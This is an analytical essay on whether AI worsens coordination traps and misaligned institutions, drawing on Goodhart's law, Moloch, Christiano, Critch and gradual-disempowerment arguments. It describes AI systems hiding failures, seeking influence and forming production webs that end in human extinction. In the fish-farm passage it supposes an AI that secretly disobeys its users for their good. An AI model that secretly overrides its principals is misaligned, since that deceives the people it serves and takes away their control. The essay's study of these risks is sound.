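# Whether AI Makes Misaligned Institutions and Coordination Failures Worse

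## How individually sensible choices produce bad collective results

Firms, public agencies and media markets often hurt the people who depend on them, even when nobody inside them means any harm. An editor dislikes a headline but runs it because a rival would have run it anyway. A school drills its pupils for a test that its own teachers think is a poor guide to learning. Philosophers and economists have studied such failures since at least the eighteenth century. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the subject more important, because software that learns from data now chooses much of what people read, sets prices and the pace of work, and helps officials decide who receives benefits. People disagree about whether AI makes these institutions more harmful, leaves them much as they were or helps people repair them, partly because they use one word for several different failures.

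A *coordination failure* is an outcome that everyone involved would prefer to leave but that nobody can leave by acting alone. *Allocation Distribution and Policy* (Bowles and Chen, 2025) gives the example of Palanpur, an Indian village where farmers sow late although their crops would grow better if they all sowed early. A farmer who sows early alone loses his seed to birds, because his is the only field with any seed in it. When a visitor asked why the villagers did not simply agree on an earlier date, one of them answered that if they knew how to do that, they would not be poor.

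An *incentive trap* is a coordination failure that persists because people who behave better lose money, votes, status or attention to those who do not. A Rhode Island lobsterman whom Bowles and Chen quote saw no reason to leave anything in the water, since the next man would take it. A fisherman gains by fishing harder however much the others hold back, so a promise to hold back does little unless somebody can enforce it. The Palanpur farmers need only a believable promise to sow early, because each farmer wants to sow early once most of the village does.

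A *misaligned institution* is an organisation or market whose rewards lead it to act against the interests it exists to serve. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses social media as an example. Users want meaningful connection, but the platform counts daily active users, advertisers count how often an advertisement appears, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each step loses part of what users wanted, so revenue can grow while they scroll compulsively.

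Daily active users are a *proxy measure*, something easy to count that people use in place of the thing that matters. Exam results are a more familiar example. When school league tables in England counted the pupils who got a grade C or above, schools focused on pupils on the border between C and D, because extra help for a pupil certain of an A, or certain to fail, would not change the count.

### Traps, agents and transfers

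In a trap, every participant ends up worse off than they could be if they cooperated, but people often use the word for situations in which somebody is doing rather well. Two other failures look similar from outside and need different remedies.

In an agency problem, a person or organisation that acts for somebody else (the agent, acting for a principal) serves its own ends instead. The textbook case is an employer who pays for effort that no contract can fully describe and that the employer cannot fully observe, so a worker who slacks gains at the employer's expense. The same problem arises when an editor chases clicks to earn a bonus while the owner cares about the paper's reputation. The owner can change the bonus or replace the editor without the agreement of rival papers.

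In a *transfer*, one party gains at another's expense. *Air pollution*, part of CORE Econ's free online economics textbook, describes banana growers whose pesticide endangers the livelihood and health of fishermen downstream. The growers' accounts don't include this harm. The fishermen may well lose more than the growers gain, but the growers benefit, so they have no reason to agree among themselves to stop. The fishermen need a law, a court or some bargaining power. In principle they could also pay the growers to stop, which would be efficient but would put the expense on the victims.

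Which description fits depends on whose interests one counts. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that misalignment can come from the objective, from what the parties know, or from the choice of principals, meaning the people whose interests have authority when interests conflict. Fixing the objective does not help people whose interests the institution doesn't count.

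### Ten newspapers

Suppose that ten newspapers each earn 10 units of profit. A paper that switches to sensational headlines adds g = 3 to its own profit. But sensational headlines also make readers trust newspapers in general a little less, so each paper that prints them lowers every paper's profit, including its own, by h = 0.5.

The first paper to switch earns 10 + 3 − 0.5 = 12.5, and the other nine fall to 9.5. However many have already switched, the next paper gains g − h = 2.5 by switching too. The last sober paper would earn 5.5, and could raise that to 8 by switching. So all ten switch, and each earns 10 + 3 − (10 × 0.5) = 8, which is 2 less than before anyone switched, although each paper made a sensible choice.

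The decline is not obvious from the inside while it happens. When five papers are sensational, each of those five still earns 10.5, which is more than the 10 it earned at the start. A sixth sensational paper brings their earnings back to 10 each, and a seventh brings them below 10.

For n papers the condition is short. Switching pays a single paper if g is greater than h. Universal switching hurts all of them if the combined damage to each paper, nh, is greater than g. The trap therefore exists when

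h < g < nh

and each paper then loses nh − g. In the example 0.5 < 3 < 5, and the loss is 5 − 3 = 2.

This example is a many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard model of a choice that benefits each player but harms them all when everyone makes it. The essayist Scott Alexander called this pattern Moloch. The example meets all three conditions for the severe form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*: every newspaper earns more when more newspapers report soberly, each earns more by being sensational whatever the others do, and total profit rises whenever one returns to sober reporting.

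When a newsroom uses AI to write headlines and test them on readers, the result depends on which of the numbers the AI changes.

| Case | g | h | One paper's gain from switching | Profit of each paper if all switch | Change from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 8 | −2 |
| Gain and harm both double | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 | −4 |
| Only the gain doubles | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 11 | +1 |
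| Only the harm doubles | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −7 |

If the gain and the harm both double, so does the loss. If only the gain doubles, the trap disappears, and the newspapers do better being sensational than they did being sober. They do worst in the last row, even though the temptation to switch has become weaker. *Amplification*, meaning harm that is greater with AI than it would have been in the same institution without it, therefore depends on how AI changes the harm as well as the gain. Evidence that AI makes bad conduct more profitable is not enough to show amplification.

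The table doesn't include readers. When each paper earns 11, the public may be worse informed than before, and the situation is then less a trap for publishers than a transfer from their readers. The claims that AI "worsens the trap" and that it "harms the public" therefore need separate evidence.

A change in payoffs can also end a dilemma without any agreement. Bowles and Chen describe two fishermen who share a stock and can each fish for four hours or nine. Each gets a payoff (the catch minus the effort) of 69.1 if both fish for four hours and 62.6 if both fish for nine. But a man who fishes for nine hours while the other stops at four gets 75.1, so both fish for nine. When the World Cup begins, each hour at sea also means an hour of missed football. Four hours becomes the better choice whatever the other man does, and the dilemma disappears until the tournament ends.

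### Goodhart's law

The newspapers in the example know that sensational headlines harm them. Institutions are often in a worse position because they rely on a proxy measure that becomes less accurate as they use it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

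David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways that pursuing a proxy can fail to serve the goal behind it, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. An editor who uses clicks as a proxy for good journalism could run into all four. The most-clicked stories will include some that were merely lucky (regressional). Clicks may follow quality among ordinary headlines but not among extreme ones (extremal). Moving a story to the top of the page raises its clicks without improving the story (causal). Reporters whose pay depends on clicks will learn to write for clicks (adversarial).

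El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a proxy measure is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the gap between measure and goal, especially on how often that gap is very large. The highest-scoring items are still mostly good ones if huge gaps are rare enough. If such gaps are fairly common (a long tail), the highest scores come mainly from the gap, and selecting for them can make matters worse.

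Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the harmful form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Their argument is about training AI systems and applies to a newsroom or a ministry only by analogy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that not every proxy turns harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always hurt the target. A newspaper that maximised the number of readers who renewed after a year would probably stay closer to what readers value than one that maximised clicks.

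Goodhart's law applies even to a monopoly, which can ruin itself by pursuing a bad target. Competition makes the error harder to correct. For example, an editor who knows that clicks are a bad target still cannot ignore them while advertisers pay by the click.

### What AI could change

Stronger optimisation of proxy measures is the change that follows most directly from Goodhart's law. Software can try thousands of headlines and fit them to each reader, while an editor can try only two or three. In the example, this raises g. Whether it also raises h depends on how far clicks and trust have diverged by then.

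AI also makes it easier to act at scale. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) that each sensibly pursue their own principal's goals but together degrade a resource they all share. In the newspaper example, cheaper publishing would increase n, the number of papers. With twenty papers instead of ten, and the same g and h, each paper's loss rises from 2 to 7.

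Automation may reduce human discretion, which is the freedom an official, manager or worker has to depart from a rule or refuse an order. Reid and colleagues point out that AI agents can act faster than people can review them, and that a reviewer who faces a constant stream of requests starts to approve them by habit. Losing discretion could increase or reduce harm, because some officials use it to spare a claimant from a senseless rule and others use it to favour a friend.

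The remaining change is that bargaining and monitoring could become easier, which appears to favour cooperation. David Hume remarked that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow, while a thousand can hardly do so, largely because an agreement among so many is hard to reach and enforce. The newspaper example shows how many would have to agree. When all ten papers are sensational, each earns 8. If m of them bind themselves to sober headlines, each member earns 10 − 0.5 × (10 − m), which is better than 8 as long as m is greater than g/h, here 6. Members of a pact of seven therefore earn 8.5 each, even though the three papers outside it earn 11.5 each. If AI raised g to 4.5 and left h unchanged, all ten papers would have to join for the pact to benefit its members.

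Any member of such a pact would gain by cheating, which is why monitoring matters. In a simple model of an employer who inspects at random, Bowles and Chen find that the worker slacks with a probability equal to the cost of an inspection divided by the wage. At a wage of 100, lowering the cost of an inspection from 20 to 5 reduces slacking from one day in five to one in twenty. But the same tools would also make it easier to cooperate at the expense of outsiders, as when firms police a price cartel that harms their customers.

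### Why amplification needs a comparison

Assessing any of these four changes requires comparing a harmful institution that uses AI with the same institution without AI, because the claim is that AI makes the harm worse.

Comparing sensational newspapers with sober ones in the same market can badly mislead a researcher, because the damage to trust falls on both groups equally and cancels out of the comparison. When five papers are sensational and five sober, the sensational papers earn 10.5 and the sober ones 7.5, so the researcher would conclude that sensationalism is worth 3 to a newspaper. But average earnings have fallen from 10 to 9, and the researcher would have to compare whole markets to see that damage.

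Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, found a gap between individual and collective preferences in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, who made choices with real money at stake. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it, but they would have paid $24 to have it switched off for all participants at their university, themselves included. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $6. To check whether students simply resented their phones, the researchers also asked about Maps, an app with no social side. Only 5 percent would have preferred a world without Maps, compared with 57 percent for TikTok and 58 percent for Instagram.

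This is good evidence of a trap, at least among students, but not evidence that AI makes the trap worse, because the experiment didn't include a version of TikTok without the recommendation algorithm. Isolating the algorithm's effect would require changing it while leaving the rest of the platform the same.

Comparing an institution before and after it adopts AI provides some evidence, but advertising revenue, budgets and laws change over the same years. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also mislead, because a firm in difficulty may be the first to try the new software. Random assignment deals with both problems where researchers can arrange it, and introducing the software office by office sometimes works nearly as well. The baseline has to be the institution's actual performance before AI. If a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses one claim in twenty, the agency has a serious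 fault, but AI amplified it only if the clerks used to wrongly refuse a smaller share.

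## The argument that AI makes badly aligned institutions worse

Most people who expect AI to increase the harm institutions do start from the observation that bad incentives have done less damage than they could have, because the people who respond to them have limits. A clerk whose manager wants fewer successful claims may be too slow, too kind or too bored to find a reason to refuse each one. If AI removes such limits while the incentives stay the same, the harm should grow. Writers on AI risk developed this argument over about a decade, each adding a new step.

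### Competition and what holds it back

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander asked why a system that everyone hates persists. He described a competition for something such as profit or votes, in which competitors can do better by giving up some other value. Those who give it up prosper, and the rest go under. Once every remaining competitor has given it up, the value is gone and nobody is further ahead than before. Alexander thought this would repeat until people could find no way to make things worse.

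Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* gives the small example of a public school system that moved the start of its year from late to early August, which gave pupils more time to prepare for the standardised tests at the end of the year. If every school does the same, none keeps its advantage, and families have lost their August holidays.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* retells another of Alexander's examples in order to criticise it. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700, but a farmer who disconnects his filter earns $999 while the others earn $699. In the notation used for the ten newspapers, g is 300, h is 1 and n is 1,000. The condition h < g < nh holds, and each farm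 loses $700 a month if they all disconnect.

Most real institutions are not as bad as this, and Alexander gave four reasons. Resources are sometimes so plentiful that people can do things that don't help them compete. Physical limits can make cruelty unprofitable, as when a slave-owner who works people to death loses their labour. Many competitions reward things that people want, since a firm wins partly by satisfying customers and a politician by satisfying voters. People also coordinate through governments, guilds, friendships and religions.

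Alexander regarded only coordination as a good reason. The other three depend on circumstances that technology can change. A coffee grower with a coffee-picking robot, for example, no longer has to offer conditions that human pickers will accept. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander took this idea to its extreme, imagining algorithm-run banks lending to algorithm-run companies that make goods for one another. Such an economy would show all the usual signs of growth without serving any human purpose.

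Nintil argues that Alexander is too gloomy about competition today, because firms have to please workers and customers as well as shareholders. Most people also care at least a little about others, which is often enough to make cooperation work. Countries have not raced to the bottom on pollution, although a simple model of competition predicts that they would. Nintil's underlying point is that "markets are people, and people have values". This is a good objection to Alexander's account of the present, but a weaker one to the argument about AI, because automation could remove the people whose values restrain competition.

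### Goals that are easy to measure

Alexander's account does not explain why a more capable technology would serve harmful conduct more than good conduct. Paul Christiano offered a reason in *What failure looks like* (2019). Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for whatever will influence him. It is harder to use trial and error to get better at helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano draws similar contrasts between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising somebody's reported life satisfaction and helping them live a good life.

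The measurable goal in each pair was always easier to pursue. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap, because it can test a huge number of strategies against any measure that gives quick results. He expects this to "combine with and amplify existing institutional and social dynamics" that already favour measurable goals.

In one of Christiano's examples, a police force tries to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first it does this mostly by policing better, but eventually it does it by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. People can respond by improving the measure or banning the trick, and Christiano expects this to work until the system is too complex for anyone to see what needs fixing. Meanwhile, people really are getting richer, so well-informed observers can disagree in good faith about whether anything has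 gone wrong.

This is a forecast, and Christiano gives no data for it. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out that the forecast depends on the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals being much larger for machine learning than for people and the institutions they have built. If AI improved both kinds of work equally, there would be no special reason to expect it to favor the measurable goals. It is less certain that the gap is larger for machine learning than it looked in 2019, because anyone can now ask a language model in ordinary words to compare a candidate's record with what Bob cares about. But the campaign can still count votes, while nobody can easily measure how well Bob understood his choice, so the campaign will find it easier to tell which version of its software works better.

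### Processes that do not depend on who runs them

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch focused less on what any single system optimises than on processes that tend toward the same result whoever carries out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Changing the whole group's mind may be the easier way to keep one member away from the restaurant.

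Critch's main story begins with software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Companies that use it pull ahead, and managers hand over more and more of their work. The most automated companies can make deals faster, and they increasingly trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up. Governments then demand better reports from the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind. All three versions end in human extinction.

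Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop, because it keeps pushing toward faster production whichever jobs are automated first. If he is right, making one company's AI behave well may change little, since a less scrupulous competitor can take over its role. He recommends working on both individual AI systems and the competitive pressure. He points out that some self-sustaining processes are good for people, and endorses a proposal to use market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

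The retellings show that the order of events need not matter. They are not evidence that the ending is likely, because Critch wrote each story so that competitive pressure overcomes every obstacle.

### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the argument its fullest form. Their six claims, in shortened form, are these:

1. Large systems such as governments and economies broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
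2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both of these weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can worsen failures in the others.
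6. If many of them fail together, people could lose the ability to influence what happens to them.

Claims 2, 3 and 4 are relevant to whether AI makes a particular institution worse, and claims 5 and 6 to whether separate harms could reinforce one another and become permanent.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term *explicit alignment* for the effect of deliberate action, such as voting out a government, boycotting a company or going on strike. *Implicit alignment* is the pull toward human interests that comes from an institution's need for human workers, officials and customers, and it works even if nobody intends it. A coffee company, for example, has to sell something people want to drink. It also has to pay people to grow, ship and serve the coffee, and their wages let them buy things from other companies. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for labour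 is about 60 percent.

Governments have similar needs. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who may refuse orders, and officials, who may use their discretion. Kulveit and colleagues compare a highly automated state to a *rentier state*, which is funded largely by oil or similar income. Such governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, although oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides their revenue.

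Kulveit and colleagues observe that people easily overlook implicit alignment because they have never seen its absence. For the same reason, its strength is hard to judge. Implicit alignment has clearly not been enough on its own, since slave economies also relied on human labour.

Claim 4 applies most directly to institutions that are already misaligned. Kulveit and colleagues write that where incentives already reward bad outcomes, "AI systems may more effectively follow these incentives", which would move the results further from what people want. In the version they published at a machine-learning conference later that year, they write that AI "may amplify existing misalignments". They offer little support for this claim. They cite Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and mention that recommendation algorithms have made online content more addictive, but they do not measure how much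 worse any institution became.

Claims 3 and 4 describe two ways AI could lead a lender to harm its borrowers. A lender that treats borrowers decently only because its staff would refuse to do otherwise could replace those staff with AI, as in claim 3. A lender that already profits from confusing its borrowers could use AI to confuse them more effectively, as in claim 4.

### Why institutions would adopt AI anyway

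Neither route leads anywhere unless institutions hand over important work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons to expect that firms will.

Competition is the most obvious pressure on firms to hand decisions to AI. A firm that requires human approval for each decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may be unable to compete at all as AI improves. AI is also easier to scale than human expertise. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power and run it day and night. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer firms that can grow this way.

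Gaps in regulation make human workers even more expensive relative to software. Employers have to respect minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, and few comparable costs apply to software. Kulveit and colleagues are right about these costs, but their phrase "regulatory vacuum" is too strong, because laws on privacy and discrimination apply to a firm's software as well as to its staff.

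The remaining pressure is that people and firms invest less in human skill. If people expect AI to take over a profession, students stop training for it and firms stop paying to train them, and the resulting shortage makes AI more necessary. This can begin before the software is good enough to do the job. The shortage also makes adoption hard to reverse, because an agency that regrets replacing its caseworkers may find no trained people left to hire.

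Governments have further motives to use AI, since they compete with other governments and want cheaper administration, and some want more control. Officials can take bribes or build up power of their own, and Kulveit and colleagues expect rulers to prefer AI systems that do neither, but those systems would also not refuse a cruel order.

These pressures explain why institutions would adopt AI, but they don't establish that the result is harmful. A hospital under the same pressures might adopt software that reads scans more accurately than tired doctors do.

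### The argument in full

The table below assembles the argument for institutions that are already misaligned. Its conclusion is that AI amplifies the harm they do.

| | Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The institution rewards conduct that harms the people it is meant to serve. | People who behave worse gain no more money, votes, status or attention than people who behave better. |
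| 2 | Human limits hold back part of the harm. | Before AI, people in the institution had already found all the harmful conduct that pays, and almost never refused to take part. |
| 3 | AI makes it easier to win those rewards by harmful means. | Those who use AI win no more than similar non-users, or win more by serving people better. |
| 4 | AI replaces people who would have refused harmful orders, or whose needs the institution had to meet. | Staff can still overrule the software, and do so as often as they used to overrule a bad rule. |
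| 5 | Pressure to adopt AI affects even leaders who would rather not use it this way. | Institutions that hold back keep their customers, staff and funding. |
| 6 | AI does not strengthen the restraints on harm by as much. | Regulators, customers and rivals who use AI prevent more harm than AI adds. |

All six premises are empirical, but premise 1 also requires a judgement about whom an institution is meant to serve, which data cannot settle. Premise 3 is probably the easiest to test, because researchers can train language models to win customers or votes and check whether the models become more deceptive. Premise 5 is harder to test, because a firm may fall behind its competitors for many reasons besides its caution about AI.

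The argument requires only one of premises 3 and 4, since each describes a separate route to harm, but it also requires premise 6. Even if AI made harm easier to commit and staff less able to refuse, total harm could fall if AI also made harm much easier to detect and punish. Proponents have the least evidence for premise 6. Among the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give for it are that AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt, and that companies can use their wealth to influence the state that regulates them. Whether these effects outweigh the help that AI gives regulators and customers depends on how large each is.

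Premises 2 and 5 are also in tension. If competition is fierce enough to force reluctant leaders to adopt AI, it should already have forced them into every profitable abuse, and AI would add nothing. The argument therefore works only where people would have behaved worse but lacked the skill, time or cooperative staff. That seems to be true of much of advertising. The argument applies less well where managers could easily have behaved worse and chose not to, because the same managers would decide how to use the AI.

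### Why an obedient system can make things worse

The argument about institutions doesn't require AI systems that disobey, although much of the worry about AI concerns such systems. The second part of Christiano's essay, for instance, is about systems that seek influence for themselves.

Suppose that 100 of the thousand fish farmers have disconnected their filters. The other 900 have not calculated what they would gain, or don't want to harm their neighbours. The 900 earn $600 a month each, and the 100 earn $900. Then every farmer asks an AI adviser how to earn more. Each adviser truthfully answers that disconnecting a filter saves $300 a month and costs the farmer only $1 in dirtier water. If the remaining 900 take the advice, everyone earns nothing. No adviser lied, ignored an instruction or had a goal of its own. The farmers would have been better off with a system that disobeyed them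 and secretly kept the filters running.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a society can drift away from human interests even when each AI system in it follows its instructions. Teaching AI systems to follow instructions more faithfully would not prevent this, because the drift comes from the instructions people have reason to give.

A sceptic may reply that obedient AI protects people more than this suggests. If every company in Critch's production web had AI that faithfully served its shareholders, the shareholders would own what the web produced. They would also need air and water, so it is hard to see why their own systems would use up both. This is a serious objection to Critch's ending, which requires either systems that stop serving their owners or owners who see the danger and still cannot agree to stop. His story includes the first, since the companies' true objectives come from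 training and nobody fully understands them.

The objection is much weaker against the claim that AI amplifies ordinary harms. Each fish farmer owns his farm outright and has an adviser that serves him faithfully, yet the farmers still ruin one another. Many of the people a company harms own no shares in it, so an AI system could serve the shareholders perfectly without protecting those people.

### Whether removing human limits favours harm

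One objection to the argument that AI increases harm by removing human limits is that the same limits have also held back good conduct. A clerk who is too busy to look for reasons to refuse a claim is also too busy to help a confused applicant with the form. A newspaper that cannot afford to test a thousand headlines cannot afford to read a thousand leaked documents either. Removing these limits might help good conduct as much as bad, or more.

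In Alexander's argument, competitors have to give up a value to gain an advantage. That is true only if they are already on what economists call the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes at which nobody can get more of one thing without giving up some of another. Most institutions are wasteful enough to be inside it, so they could make more profit and treat people better at the same time. A new technology can also push the frontier outward. *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier* suggests that institutions may still drift toward profit because profit is easier to optimise than value. This is close to Christiano's point about measurement and is uncertain for the same reasons.

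A better reply is that even if AI could help good and bad conduct equally, its effect depends on which is more profitable. Suppose that AI helps an engineer design a filter that costs $100 a month instead of $300. If every fish farmer used it, each would earn $900, more than they could have earned by cooperating before. But a farmer who disconnects the new filter still gains $99, so they all disconnect and earn nothing. Unless the farmers can enforce an agreement, the new filter helps only if its monthly cost falls below $1, the damage a farmer's waste does to his own farm. People can therefore have reason to adopt even a small improvement in ways of behaving badly at once, while leaving a large improvement in ways of behaving well unused.

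This makes the argument work for institutions that clearly reward harmful conduct more than good conduct. But most institutions reward a mixture of the two. A lender, for example, can make money by confusing borrowers, but also by judging more accurately who will be able to repay. If AI greatly improves the lender's judgement and only slightly improves its ability to confuse people, borrowers may be better off even though the lender is just as greedy.

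The mixture also depends on what the people affected can find out. In one of Alexander's imagined cases, coffee growers save money by using a toxic pesticide. Nintil replies that they would get away with it only until a laboratory, a government or the customers noticed. Cheaper testing would make that happen sooner. The argument should therefore hold better for a lender whose borrowers discover only years later that they signed a bad contract than for a restaurant whose customers can taste the food.

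## The argument that institutions decide what AI does

Some scholars conclude that AI has no general tendency to make institutions worse. They expect its effects to depend on the rules, habits and interests of whoever adopts it, so the same scheduling software might exhaust workers in one country and hardly trouble them in another. Similarly, a lender and a restaurant that bought the same software would probably treat their customers differently, because the law and their customers demand different things of them.

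### How long adoption takes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they expect its effects on society to arrive slowly enough for institutions to shape them. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor.

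Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text. Innovation turns the method into a product. Diffusion is the spread of the product through society. A review of their work in the law journal Jotwell gives a legal example, in which a new language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms in general to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the largest effects to take decades.

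Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change how they work as well as buy the technology. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with the electrification of factories. Factory owners gained little from replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work, which took decades. A law firm that buys an AI tool for legal research but still bills by the hour may be at the first step.

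If diffusion is slow, regulators and customers can see a harm while it is small and respond to it, even if nobody predicted it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI companions took most observers by surprise, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted had not materialised. They therefore put more weight on resilience, the ability to cope with many kinds of harm, than on forecasting particular harms.

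In 2025 they argued that keeping AI under control required no drastic policy interventions, but their confidence in existing institutions seems to have fallen since. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still regard organisational change as the main bottleneck, but they now call for "dramatic institutional change" and criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself.

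Adoption by late 2026 fits the forecast better in some places than in others. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory and designated 445 of them "high-impact", while the government was cutting its expert staff. The inventory shows broad adoption, but it counts a tool that tidies up meeting notes and a tool that screens benefit claims as one use each, so it cannot measure how much the work has changed.

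The change looks smaller in private life. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the transformation could take a century. Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI in an entirely ordinary way. Both accounts are impressions, not measurements, though they agree with what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

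However, individuals can adopt AI faster than the organisations they deal with, because they don't have to reorganise an office first. *The downside of robot solutionism* (Farrell, 2026) discusses a report in *The Economist* that frustrated British citizens were using AI to file objections and appeals, and that the resulting volume threatened to overwhelm the state. An agency that needs years to rebuild its procedures may have only months to respond.

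Slow effects can also be harmful. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects at the start do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Even if it is, we can infer from slow diffusion only when the effects will come, not whether they will be good or bad. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence to be gradual too. Time to adapt helps only if somebody has a reason to use it. The ten newspapers, for example, would have no more reason to give up sensational headlines if they had ten years to adapt instead of one.

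### Markets and bureaucracies as lossy summaries

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make a different argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They group language models with markets, bureaucracies and democracies, all of which help people manage a society too large for any one person to understand. They take this idea from Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and early AI and argued that people usually settle for a good enough solution because they cannot work out the best one.

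Each of these institutions depends on what Farrell and Shalizi call *coarse-graining*, which summarizes a situation by keeping some features and dropping the rest. The price of coffee lets a buyer compare two bags without knowing anything about the farms. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes such summaries as *lossy* because they are selective and nobody can reconstruct the original from them. A language model is a lossy summary of an enormous body of text.

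The details a summary leaves out can make some people richer and others poorer. Farrell and Shalizi give an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades. Buyers no longer had to inspect every load, which made trade much easier. But the grades also let the owners of grain elevators buy good and poor grain separately and mix them until the mixture just qualified for the better grade. Farmers felt they were losing money but had trouble explaining how, because the grading system looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect citizens to have similar trouble describing what AI is doing to them.

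The Chicago example is less reassuring than the label "social technology" might suggest. A new way of processing information caused the harm, which lasted partly because the victims couldn't describe it. But the example also supports the claim that institutions decide the outcome, since the same grades would have hurt farmers less if the elevator owners had not been free to mix grain.

### What talk of runaway systems leaves out

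Farrell and Shalizi think that forecasts about very powerful AI rest on a poor account of what bureaucracies do. They mainly criticize *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), in which Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly everything, could push a society toward either a despotic state or a state too weak to govern. In one scenario that Bullock and colleagues consider, a single vast system carries out all of a bureaucracy's tasks, so nothing in the ruler's orders would be lost before they were carried out.

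But officials do more than pass on orders. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, an American agency that created public jobs, had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. How much of one goal to give up for the other is a political question that neither calculation nor greater intelligence can settle. A computer can apply a given weighting, but someone has to choose it, and officials at every level revise it as awkward cases come up.

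Subordinates also have their own interests. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by measures such as economic growth, and the officials have responded by manipulating the statistics. If the leaders relied on reports from a language model instead, Farrell and Shalizi expect that junior officials would keep trying to mislead them, because the officials can arrange for the model to read documents that make them look good. Whether leaders or subordinates would have the advantage depends on who controls the documents and who can check them.

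Another objection is that developers train statistical models to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations. A model that summarises thousands of public comments on a proposed rule will probably find the common complaints but may miss the one comment that describes a problem nobody had thought of.

Farrell and Shalizi also argue that language models become less coherent the longer they reason, and that making models larger won't readily fix this. This part of their case is the most vulnerable to technical progress, which Kapoor and colleagues describe as rapid on tasks whose results are easy to check. The point about trade-offs would hold even if models never made a mistake.

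These objections are strong against the idea of a machine state that carries out its ruler's will perfectly, but much weaker against the claim that AI amplifies ordinary harms, because AI can do that without working perfectly. For example, a lender can use a model to confuse most of its borrowers even if the model handles unusual borrowers badly.

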